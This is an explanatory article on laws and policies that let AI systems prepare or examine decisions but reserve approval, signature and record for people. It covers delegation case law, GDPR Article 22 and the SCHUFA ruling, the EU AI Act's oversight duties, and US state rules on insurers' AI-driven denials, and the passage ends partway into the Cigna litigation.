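# Barring AI systems from approving or signing decisions reserved for people

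## What it means to examine, approve, sign and be recorded as the decider

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions about people and money. AI programs sort applications, read documents and draft assessments, and then an official, a manager or a doctor decides. Some laws, professional rules and company policies require this division of work, letting AI prepare or examine certain classes of decision but forbidding it to approve them, sign them or be recorded as the decider. A decision that only a person may take under such a rule is a reserved decision. These rules exist in fields as different as health insurance, dismissal, patent filing and the command of nuclear weapons. Their wording differs a good deal, but they all need to distinguish advice from decision.

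That line can be hard to find in an office, because what people call a decision is usually a series of separate acts by several people. A hypothetical case makes these acts easier to see.

### One grant application, seven acts

An allotment society wants to dig a pond and repair a drainage ditch. The work will cost £60,000, and the society asks a county environment fund for £48,000 of it. Under the fund's rules, an applicant must be a registered charity, pay a fifth of the cost itself and hold its land for at least ten more years. The fund's director may waive any of these conditions, and only the director may award or refuse a grant. A case officer prepares the file, and a finance office makes the payments.

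The officer first gathers the charity register entry, the lease, the accounts and two builders' quotations. If AI does this, the work goes faster, but the director then relies on papers that no colleague selected. If the program misses a letter in which the landlord offers to extend the lease, that letter will be missing from every later step. A bar on AI approval does not cover this step, because collecting documents does not commit the fund to anything.

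To examine a case or proposal is to check it and report findings, without making the act take effect. Here the findings are that the society is a charity, that it has its £12,000, and that its lease has seven years to run where the rules require ten. AI might produce this report as well as the officer does, or it might misread a renewal clause, but the bar allows it to examine in either case. Letting AI do this work is often the reason a rule-maker bars it from approving instead of banning it from the file altogether.

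Recommending adds a proposed outcome, such as refusing the application or awarding the money on condition that the landlord extends the lease, so the director no longer starts from an open question. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for settling how much independence an organisation should give an AI system, places presenting information and recommending a course of action on separate levels. It also points out that a recommendation can have serious effects even if the system carries nothing out. Nobody has yet tested the method in use, but the grant fund illustrates this point. If the director reads only the applications that the program scores above 70 out of 100, an application that scores 65 fails without any person refusing it. AI use is usually called advisory when a person weighs the output before deciding, and decisive when the output settles the outcome,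 in form or in practice. Rejecting the application because it scored 65 is decisive use, whatever the fund's handbook calls it, and a bar that covers only formal approval would not prevent it.

To approve a decision is to give the consent without which it has no effect. Every bar on AI approval centres on this act. The director now waives the ten-year condition, because the ditch floods the neighbouring gardens every winter, and approves the £48,000 grant. Until she does, the society has only a promising application. If AI gave this consent, the fund would have committed its money without any person having chosen to commit it.

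The director's signature on the award letter shows that the approval is hers. By signing, she may also certify that certain facts hold or that the case meets certain standards, which means stating this formally and answering for it. For example, the letter might say that the award complies with the fund's charter. Very little changes if software prints her signature once she has decided. But if it prints her signature on every letter with a score above 70, the software has in substance approved the grants, and the signature conceals this. The bar therefore forbids AI to sign as the approver or to apply a person's signature in place of that person's decision, but it need not forbid software from printing the signature after the person has decided.

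Carrying out the decision means paying the money. A bar on AI approval generally allows AI to do this, provided the payment matches what the director approved. Cuneo and colleagues use a fictional banking assistant to show one way to ensure this. The customer's approval covers an exact account, payee, amount, currency and date. Any change needs a fresh approval, and the assistant has no credential that would let it bypass the check. In the grant fund, a program that sent the £48,000 to a contractor's account instead of the society's would have gone beyond carrying out the decision by making a choice of its own.

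The last act is recording. The decider of record is the person or body the file names as having made the decision. Under a bar, AI may type the entry but may not be named in it as the decider. An entry naming the director is no better than one naming the AI if she never considered the case, and a reader of the file could not tell whether she had. Some statutes settle who decided with a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. The banking design instead keeps the proposal, the customer's approval, the authorisation and the completed transaction as separate, linked records, so that an auditor can later see who did what.

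### The same analysis, with and without effect

Suppose the program's examination report and the director's own note on the application agree word for word that, given the lease, the flooding and the budget, the fund should waive the condition and pay. The society would keep its grant if the report vanished, but it would have no grant if the director had never consented, however good the report was. This is because the fund's rules make the grant depend on one person's consent, not on the quality of the reasoning.

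The director also has to answer for the decision. If a rejected applicant, the auditor or the fund's board wants to know why the fund waived a condition for the allotment society, they will ask her. The officer may have to explain a mistake in the file, and the supplier a fault in the program, but neither of them awarded the money. The director cannot reply that someone else did the analysis, because she was free to reject it.

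If approval differs from examination only in its effect and in who answers for it, a director can approve a whole list of recommendations without thinking, by selecting them all and clicking. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a recommendation without forming a judgment of one's own. Meaningful review, its opposite, is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. A solely automated decision is one in which no person is meaningfully involved, so a decision can be solely automated even if a person signed it.

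People can also rubber-stamp other people's recommendations, and a recent American rule on federal grants tries to prevent this. President Trump's executive order of August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, covers money that federal agencies award at their discretion. According to the National Law Review, each agency head must designate a senior political appointee to review and approve these awards. Expert reviewers may still advise, but the appointee may not treat their recommendations as binding in practice. Cooley's *New Executive Order Increases Oversight of Award and Performance of Federal Grants* (2025) adds that appointees must use independent judgment and may not "routinely defer" to what others recommend. The order therefore regulates how approvers reach their decisions as well as who they are, which a plain bar on AI approval does not attempt. But independence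 from advisers does not guarantee a better decision. Appointees must also check, where applicable, that an award advances the president's policy priorities, which will concern anyone who thinks scientific reviewers are better judges of research.

### What the older law of delegation settles

Long before computers existed, ministers and agency heads signed papers that other people had prepared. Courts and government lawyers had to work out how much of a decision the named decider could hand over, and their answers depend on which of the seven acts is involved.

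The strictest standard comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear." In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture had signed an order fixing the maximum rates agents could charge for selling cattle at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the testimony and an Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument. The agents brought fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their briefs, and knew of the case only from talking to his staff. The lower court struck out these allegations as irrelevant, but the Supreme Court reinstated them. Chief Justice Hughes reasoned that the statute required a "full hearing", and that a hearing is worth nothing if the person who makes the findings has not considered the evidence.

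Hughes accepted that assistants could make inquiries, an examiner could take the evidence, and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, so he did not expect the Secretary to sit through the testimony. In the terms of the grant example, other people may gather facts and examine, but the officer who makes the determination has to weigh the evidence that justifies it. The Court was troubled that the Secretary took responsibility for the order without having heard anything, while the Acting Secretary, who had heard the argument, took none. If the Secretary had assigned the whole task to his assistant, including the order, the case would have raised only the separate question of delegation, which the Court left open.

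The government's lawyers had warned that agencies might be paralysed if anyone could challenge a signed order by asking how carefully the official had considered it. They wanted the courts to presume that officials do their duty. The order included the words "careful consideration of the entire record", but the U.S. Supreme Court did not treat them as conclusive, because an agency could then satisfy any procedural condition by asserting that it had done so. The agents therefore won the right to prove their allegations, though the Court did not find that the allegations were true. Two years later, in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court held the rate order invalid because the agents had not received the full hearing that the statute required.

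Hughes limited the rule to proceedings that resemble a judge's work, with evidence, findings and an order based on them, and distinguished these from ordinary executive action. Decisions by the director of a grant fund would probably count as executive action.

English law is much more relaxed about ordinary executive action. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a factory challenged its wartime requisition. The power to requisition it belonged to the Commissioners of Works, whose First Commissioner was the minister, but an assistant secretary, a civil servant in the ministry, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal saw nothing wrong with this. Lord Greene said that ministers have far too many functions to attend to each in person. The case summary *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* quotes him as saying that, constitutionally, the official's decision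 is the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and also for the choice of official if he gives important work to someone too junior to do it.

*Carltona* thus allows the decider of record to be someone other than the person who made the decision. Both *Carltona* and *Morgan* presuppose that somebody competent considered the case, though they seem at first to conflict. In *Carltona* the assistant secretary had considered it, and in *Morgan* the Secretary of Agriculture had to. Neither court had to address what happens when nobody did. Lord Greene also relied on the officials' standing and experience, and it is not obvious how much of his reasoning would apply to a program.

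Parliament can displace the *Carltona* principle, and one statute did so in a way that separated signing an order from making it. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order for the detention without trial of Gerry Adams in Northern Ireland. The legislation allowed a junior minister to sign, but the power to make the order arose only where "it appears to the Secretary of State" that the person was involved in terrorism. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had looked at the case. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court found this wording clear enough to displace the principle. The UKSC Blog describes the result as a "segregation of roles", since several ministers could sign such an order but only the Secretary of State could make it. Because the order was invalid, the court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape from custody, almost half a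 century after the order was signed. The ruling has been criticised, including in Policy Exchange's *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case* (2020).

The same division is reversed in the United States, where nobody disputes that the president must personally decide whether to approve a bill, but he need not personally sign it. Under the Constitution, a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature...* (2005), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law from within the Justice Department, concludes that once he has decided, he may tell a subordinate to affix his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. The opinion does not suggest that he could delegate the decision to approve.

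They rested this on an old common-law rule, the "principle of signatures", under which a name that another person writes on my instruction counts as my signature. They traced the rule from seventeenth-century English cases to its use by American officials. In 1824 the Attorney General, William Wirt, considered a Treasury Secretary who could not write because of illness. Wirt allowed him to use a stamp, reasoning that the mark comes from the officer's assent and is evidence of it. He assumed that the Secretary could still see what he was signing, so that nobody could slip him the wrong paper. A 1917 opinion let the Farm Loan Commissioner have his signature engraved on the certificates that bonds carried, so long as each was his "own conscious and deliberate act" and he satisfied himself, before the bonds went out, that the certificate was true. Under that second condition, an official who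 certifies a statement with a machine-made signature must still know that the statement is correct.

The 2005 opinion is advice to a president, not a court ruling, though presidents have relied on it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does "Sign" Mean?* discusses President Obama's plan to have his signature affixed to a bill while he was abroad. More recently, as the Pacific Research Institute recounts, President Trump declared void a batch of pardons that President Biden had signed in his last days in office, and the opinion returned to public debate, although it concerned bills, not pardons. Under the opinion's reasoning, it must be shown that the president made the decision, and the use of an autopen is secondary. A machine signature is weaker evidence of that decision than a handwritten one.

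### Three kinds of rule

Rules that keep people in decisions differ in what they do, but people often conflate them in public debate. The grant fund could adopt any of three such rules.

A rule could bar AI systems from approving decisions, so that no award or refusal takes effect without the director's consent. The rule would not specify how carefully she must consider each decision, so she could comply by clicking through a list at midnight. One variant, the refusal-only bar, lets AI grant requests but reserves refusals for people. Under it, an AI system could award the allotment society its money, but only the director could turn the society down.

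A duty of human review sets a standard for the quality of a person's involvement. The fund would have to ensure that a competent person looks at the application, with the papers available and the power to depart from the program's result, before the outcome takes effect. The midnight clicking breaches this duty, but an outsider will struggle to prove it, much as the cattle agents in Kansas City could only allege "on information and belief" what the Secretary had failed to read.

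Under a right to human reconsideration, the program may decide alone, and the applicant may then ask a person to decide again. If the fund receives 1,000 applications, the program refuses 600, and 30 of the refused applicants object, people review only 30 cases. The other 570 refusals stand without anyone having read them. The right does little for a society that does not know about it or needs its ditch mended before winter. But the fund's staff can concentrate on cases where someone thinks there is a mistake.

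A rule can combine a right to reconsideration, a duty of review and a bar on AI approval, and its title is a poor guide to which of them it contains. One test is whether an outcome that no person has seen can take effect. It can under a right to reconsideration, but not under a duty of review. A bar on AI approval formally prevents this, although it may still happen in practice.

Rule-makers tend to reserve a decision for people when a mistake would do severe harm, when nobody could undo it, or when the criteria leave real room for discretion. Sometimes the concern is legitimacy, because those affected will accept the outcome only from someone entitled to impose it. Courts weigh similar factors when deciding whether a minister must act in person. In *Adams*, the UK Supreme Court considered the gravity of the consequences along with the language and structure of the statute. It also discussed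 a case with the opposite outcome, about the minimum terms that prisoners with life sentences must serve. Few decisions are graver for the prisoner, but there had been at least 274 such cases in 1990 alone, and the judges accepted that the Home Secretary could leave them to his junior ministers.

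## European data protection law: when a score already counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 is Europe's closest equivalent to a general bar on decisions by machine. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has serious consequences for them. Only human beings have this right, so a loan applicant can rely on it, but the allotment society could not. The article does not mention AI or name any official who must sign anything.

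### What Article 22 forbids and what it allows

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a debt. The regulation does not define "decision", but recital 71, part of its explanatory preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The wording of the article covers more than refusals. An automatically granted loan, for example, creates a contract and so has legal effects.

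The EU's highest court held in 2023 that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, so a lender that ignores it breaks the law even if no applicant complains. The article itself uses the word "right", which might suggest that the rule applies only when somebody invokes it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* also presents it to the public as a right.

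An organisation may still decide by automated means alone if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The organisation must also tell people that it takes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

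Article 22 therefore combines a duty of human review outside the exceptions with a right to human reconsideration inside them. The grant fund could have adopted either rule without the other. A lender that can rely on the contract exception has to provide only human reconsideration.

### The agency, the bank and the score

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, had its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

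SCHUFA calculates how likely consumers are to meet their payments and sends the scores to banks and other businesses. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes that each person will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions about contracts.

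The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22.

The judges considered the conditions in order, starting with whether there was a decision. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the judges read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.

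In a single paragraph, the judges dealt with the condition that the decision be solely automated. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the calculation as automated in its question. Because the judges had treated the agency's score as the decision, they looked at how the agency produced it, not at what a loan officer did with it afterwards. The presence of a loan officer therefore could not take the score outside the rule at this stage.

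The Court of Justice considered the bank's conduct under the condition about effects. According to the Wiesbaden court, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that such a score at least affects the applicant significantly. Where the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit, calculating it is itself the decision. The test in the formal ruling is whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score, a phrase taken from the Wiesbaden court's question.

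The Court of Justice also had a practical reason for treating the score itself as a decision. If the score were only a preparatory act and the bank's refusal the only decision, OQ could not require SCHUFA to explain the logic of the score, because SCHUFA would not be taking automated decisions. She might be able to require an explanation from the bank if its refusal was itself solely automated, but a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The Court called this a lacuna in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by having one company do the automated work and another take the formal decision.

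Under the judgment, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores if one of the exceptions applies and it provides the safeguards attached to that exception. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German provision on scoring could supply the authorisation, but it had serious doubts about that provision, which regulates the use of a score and not its creation. The Court of Justice left the point to Wiesbaden, but observed that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if it had no valid legal basis. A national law authorising scoring would also have to comply with the rest of the GDPR, including its rules on accuracy and on lawful grounds for using data.

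The immediate change for suppliers of scores was that they, too, had to comply. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, written for the law firm Bird & Bird, Boardman points out that the obligation now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

### What is left of the word "advisory"

SCHUFA's clients were free to lend to people with low scores. In the grant example's terms, the agency examined and the bank approved, so the bank was the decider of record. The score still counted as the decision because banks hardly ever lent to someone whose score was insufficient. A supplier cannot change that by writing in its contract that the score is for guidance only.

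Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on how it is used. Two banks might buy the same score. One refuses 97 of every 100 applicants who fall below a certain level. The other has its staff compare the score with payslips and rent payments, and lends to 40 of those 100. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, calculating the score is probably a decision for the first bank's applicants but probably not for the second's. This is awkward for the agency that sells the score, because its legal position depends on what its clients do with it.

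The judgment gives no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score. The Wiesbaden court found that lenders followed the score in "almost all cases", so the judges did not have to consider a lender that follows it seven times out of ten. The rate of agreement is also an imperfect guide to reliance, because if a score is accurate, loan officers who read every file carefully might still refuse nearly everyone with a low one. They could fairly argue that their own reading led to the refusals, but they would need evidence, such as notes made before they saw the score, or a record of cases in which they departed from it and why. California's No Robo Bosses Act raises much the same difficulty with its test of whether an employer "primarily relies" on an output.

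The court's reasoning does not seem limited to credit. A company that ranks job applicants for employers who interview only the top ten is in a similar position to SCHUFA. It is uncertain whether courts will extend the judgment that far, but the argument that a person makes the final decision is now a weak defence where that person nearly always follows the ranking.

### What the person must be able to do

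SCHUFA concerned two companies, and the judges did not have to settle how much human involvement is enough when one organisation both runs the program and takes the decision. The usual starting point for that question is a set of guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of Europe's national data protection regulators, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. The guidelines are not binding law, but regulators work from them.

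Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who rubber-stamps the program's results. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A clerk who understands the file but may not depart from the score would not qualify, nor would a manager who may overrule the score but does not know what it measures. Organisations should also record how much people are involved and at what stage.

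A bank that buys scores may find the data requirement the hardest to meet. Its loan officer may be experienced and free to approve the loan, but if the agency keeps the factors and their weights secret, she cannot check whether the score reflects a debt the applicant has already paid. She can only compare the score with the rest of the file.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal judged the quality of a human review in April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that in one case Uber told drivers it had closed their accounts for fraud, so they could no longer work through the app and lost substantial income. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber gave three of the four drivers no specific details of the alleged fraud and told all four that its decision was final.

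Uber argued that employees had investigated before it closed the accounts, but the court was not satisfied that their involvement had been much more than symbolic. A deactivation could therefore count as solely automated even though employees had taken part. The ruling also left it to Uber to show that their involvement was meaningful, because drivers cannot see what happened in Uber's offices, while Uber can produce the reviewers' notes and explain what, if anything, they examined.

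Companion rulings issued the same day concerned less dramatic uses of data. According to WageIndicator, drivers asked Uber how it matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings, while Ola drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The court treated several of these processes, including the fraud score, as automated decisions. It thereby anticipated the Court of Justice's position on credit scores, which, like fraud scores, are formally just information that somebody may act on.

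The drivers were mainly asking for explanations, and the rulings gave them a right to information but did not give them their work back. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court would not let the platforms use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to follow the April decision, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The finding that a review had been symbolic entitled the drivers to learn why they had lost their accounts.

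### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 applies to an organisation that takes a decision about someone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also places duties on the companies that build AI systems. Its Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes as high-risk many systems used to assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide on dismissals.

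Under the Act, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. She must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If only a senior manager may press the override button, the interface would meet part of the design duty, but the organisation would still risk breaching Article 26.

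Article 14 of the AI Act generally allows a high-risk system to produce an outcome by itself, provided that someone can oversee it and step in. Overseers must be made aware of automation bias, but this does not guarantee that they will resist it, and whether they do is a question for experiments. A lender that uses an AI credit score therefore has to satisfy both the AI Act and the GDPR, and good oversight under the AI Act would not by itself give it an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

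Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people by, for example, comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium camera matches a visitor to a list of banned supporters, the stadium may not turn him away when only one guard has checked the match.

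The two-person requirement comes closer than the rest of Article 14 to a bar on AI approval, but the two people only have to confirm who the visitor is, and one person could still decide what to do about him. Separate checks make it less likely that one reviewer copies the other, but they help less when a blurred image misleads both reviewers or when both believe the system is rarely wrong. EU or national law may lift the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where that law treats the requirement as disproportionate. A false match can do great harm in those settings, so the exception removes some of the protection where people may need it most.

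None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gave the proposed dates as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III to the Act, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The reasons were delays in technical standards, guidance and setting up national authorities. Digital Policy Alert records that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the amending regulation on 29 June 2026. The National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July with those dates. Credit scoring, recruitment and remote biometric identification fall under Annex III, so the earlier date applies to them. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main protection.

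### Britain's new rule and the Commission's proposal

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that it has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and have been in force since February 2026.

The new articles end Britain's general bar on significant decisions made by automated processing alone. An organisation may now make them in most cases, as long as it gives the person information about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Such decisions remain prohibited, with exceptions, if they use sensitive data.

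The Act is clearer than the EU text about when a decision is solely automated. A decision qualifies if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they could tighten or relax the test without a new Act. The Court of Justice decided SCHUFA after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take the ruling into account but are not bound by it. A British court could therefore treat a credit score as mere preparation for the bank's decision.

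In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would rewrite the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also settle a dispute about the contract exception, which covers decisions "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading, automation is never necessary if a person could have decided instead. People decided loan applications for centuries, so the exception would rarely apply on that reading.

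Under recital 38 of the Commission's proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a human's ability to take a decision would not prevent an organisation from automating it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation should choose a less intrusive one. Lenders would benefit most from this. A scoring agency might gain less, since the applicant wants a contract with the bank.

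The proposal has met resistance. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in February 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, they thought the changes to automated decision-making needed clarification to be meaningful and legally sound. In March, the digital rights network EDRi reported on an early compromise among the member states and welcomed the apparent removal of several amendments, including the one to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

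The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists a change to Article 22 among the amendments. This is consistent with EDRi's reading of the earlier draft, although a news summary could easily omit a technical clause. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which could still follow the Commission's version. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the original Article 22 remains in force across the EU.

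## Health insurance in US states: refusals reserved for clinicians

Several US states let health insurers use software to help grant cover, but allow only a licensed professional to refuse it. This rule is one-sided, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which can apply to the automatic approval of a loan as well as its refusal.

Many American insurers require patients to get permission before certain treatments, a step called prior authorization. A patient who skips it may have to pay the whole bill. The insurer checks whether the plan covers the treatment and whether it is medically necessary for the patient. For example, an insurer might approve a back scan only if six weeks of physiotherapy have failed. Insurers also check medical necessity after treatment, when they decide whether to pay a claim. Checking medical necessity, before or after treatment, is called utilization review.

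Insurers have used computers for years to screen requests faster than staff can. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 61% of physicians feared that insurers' use of unregulated AI would increase denials. Legislators in both parties shared that worry, though the survey didn't measure insurers' conduct. According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen.

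### What California's SB 1120 reserves

*California SB 1120* (2024) provides that AI, algorithms and other software tools "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. The ban also covers partial approvals. If a doctor requests twenty sessions of physiotherapy, an insurer cannot let a program reduce them to twelve on those grounds.

A delay can do as much harm as a refusal to a patient with a growing tumour. An insurer generally has up to five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger. SB 1120 does not define delay. A program that approves easy requests in seconds and sends the others to a doctor makes some patients wait, but a court would probably not call this a forbidden delay if the doctor met the deadline, since insurers could otherwise hardly use software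 to sort requests.

Under California's SB 1120, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that state law already provided for licensed reviewers. SB 1120 added an explicit ban on refusals by software and conditions for using software in these decisions.

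Under those conditions, a program must use the patient's own history and circumstances where they apply, and may not rely solely on group data. For example, if the average patient with a broken hip spends seventeen days in a nursing home, the program may use that average, but it must also account for the fact that a particular patient lives alone and cannot yet climb stairs.

It is less clear whether SB 1120 also reserves approvals. *Healthcare AI 2025* (Brown and Grimm, 2025) says that a licensed professional must decide any question of medical necessity, even when the result is approval. The wording partly supports this, because finding a treatment necessary is also a determination of necessity. But the ban lists only denying, delaying and modifying, and another clause lets "health plan personnel" approve requests while reserving denials and modifications for licensed professionals. SB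 1120 also regulates the information behind a program's "determination", which would make little sense if programs could not make any. The reading that only refusals are reserved therefore fits the text better, though a cautious insurer might have clinicians check approvals too.

When an insurer refuses, delays or modifies a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call that professional and question the decision. The call will be uncomfortable for a professional who has never opened the file, and that prospect may improve reviews more than the threat of a fine.

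The state's managed care regulator checks compliance during periodic inspections of health plans and may impose a penalty for each failure to comply, although the relevant section sets no amount. Parallel rules apply to the insurers that the California Department of Insurance supervises, and the department's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), requires them to open their tools to inspection. Inspecting a tool shows what it recommends, but an inspector also needs to know what the doctor did next, and SB 1120 does not require health plans to record how long each review takes.

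### Arizona, Colorado and Georgia

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial of a claim or prior authorization for lack of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source." The bill never mentions AI, but this rule covers a program's recommendations as well as a nurse's. Because it bars only relying "solely" on a recommendation, a director could still follow the program after a glance at the file. The director reviews a "denial", so the insurer may also present a refusal that a person or program has already drafted.

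An earlier House version of the Arizona Legislature's bill would have forbidden insurers to use AI to deny claims. It would also have made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a claim without reviewing it individually, giving doctors a personal reason to take more time. The final law contains neither provision. Becker's *New Arizona law bars AI from final say in denials*, citing the state's medical association, describes the law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair account of the effect, but the law achieves it by regulating the doctor. Arizona already required the medical director who made a denial to sign it, according to the Legislature's summary of existing law.

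The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), due to take effect on 1 January 2027, lets AI assist with utilization review, "including expedited approvals." An insurer may not deny cover for lack of medical necessity solely on an AI system's output. A competent licensed professional must first review and approve the denial, but the bill does not require that professional's judgment to be independent.

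The law also covers less than its official summary suggests. *Health Care and Insurance* (2026), by the Colorado Legislative Council Staff, describes the law as requiring "independent approval" for any "denial or delay". The enacted clause omits both delay and independence, so a program could leave a request waiting without breaching it. Colorado requires more evidence from insurers than California does. Insurers must tell regulators at which points they use AI and what qualifications the reviewers have, and their AI systems must keep audit logs.

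The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) requires the least of the clinician. AI may "participate in decision-making processes", but it may not issue a refusal to a patient until a person has conducted a review in which a clinical peer "participates". A clinical peer is a health professional licensed in a relevant specialty. After the review, the AI system may apparently issue the refusal itself. AI may not supersede the peer's judgment, but this rule protects a patient much less when the reviewer forms no view than when the reviewer disagrees with the program. RISE Health describes the law as requiring a licensed provider's approval, but the word "approve" does not appear in the operative clause. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, described it more accurately in WGAU's *Georgia moves to keep humans involved in AI healthcare decisions*, saying that there has to be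 "a human in the process". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California and Colorado forbid AI from refusing care on its own. Arizona's law has a similar effect without naming AI, and it sets a demanding standard for the reviewer. Georgia mainly requires a qualified person to take part.

Louisiana considered going further than any of them. The Louisiana Senate's *SB 246* (2026), as amended by its insurance committee, would have required a licensed physician to sign every refusal. Any refusal to which AI had materially contributed would have been invalid unless the insurer could show that it had reached the result independently. The Amsterdam court placed a similar burden on Uber. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that the bill failed. Oklahoma advanced a proposal that would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment.

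### Cigna's batches and UnitedHealth's predictions

Two lawsuits show why the exact wording matters. In the first, which concerns Cigna, nobody disputes that doctors took part in the refusals. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected mismatched claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

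Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. According to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, they allege that Cigna rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires. In their statement in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say that Cigna's physician reviewers used the algorithm to deny claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

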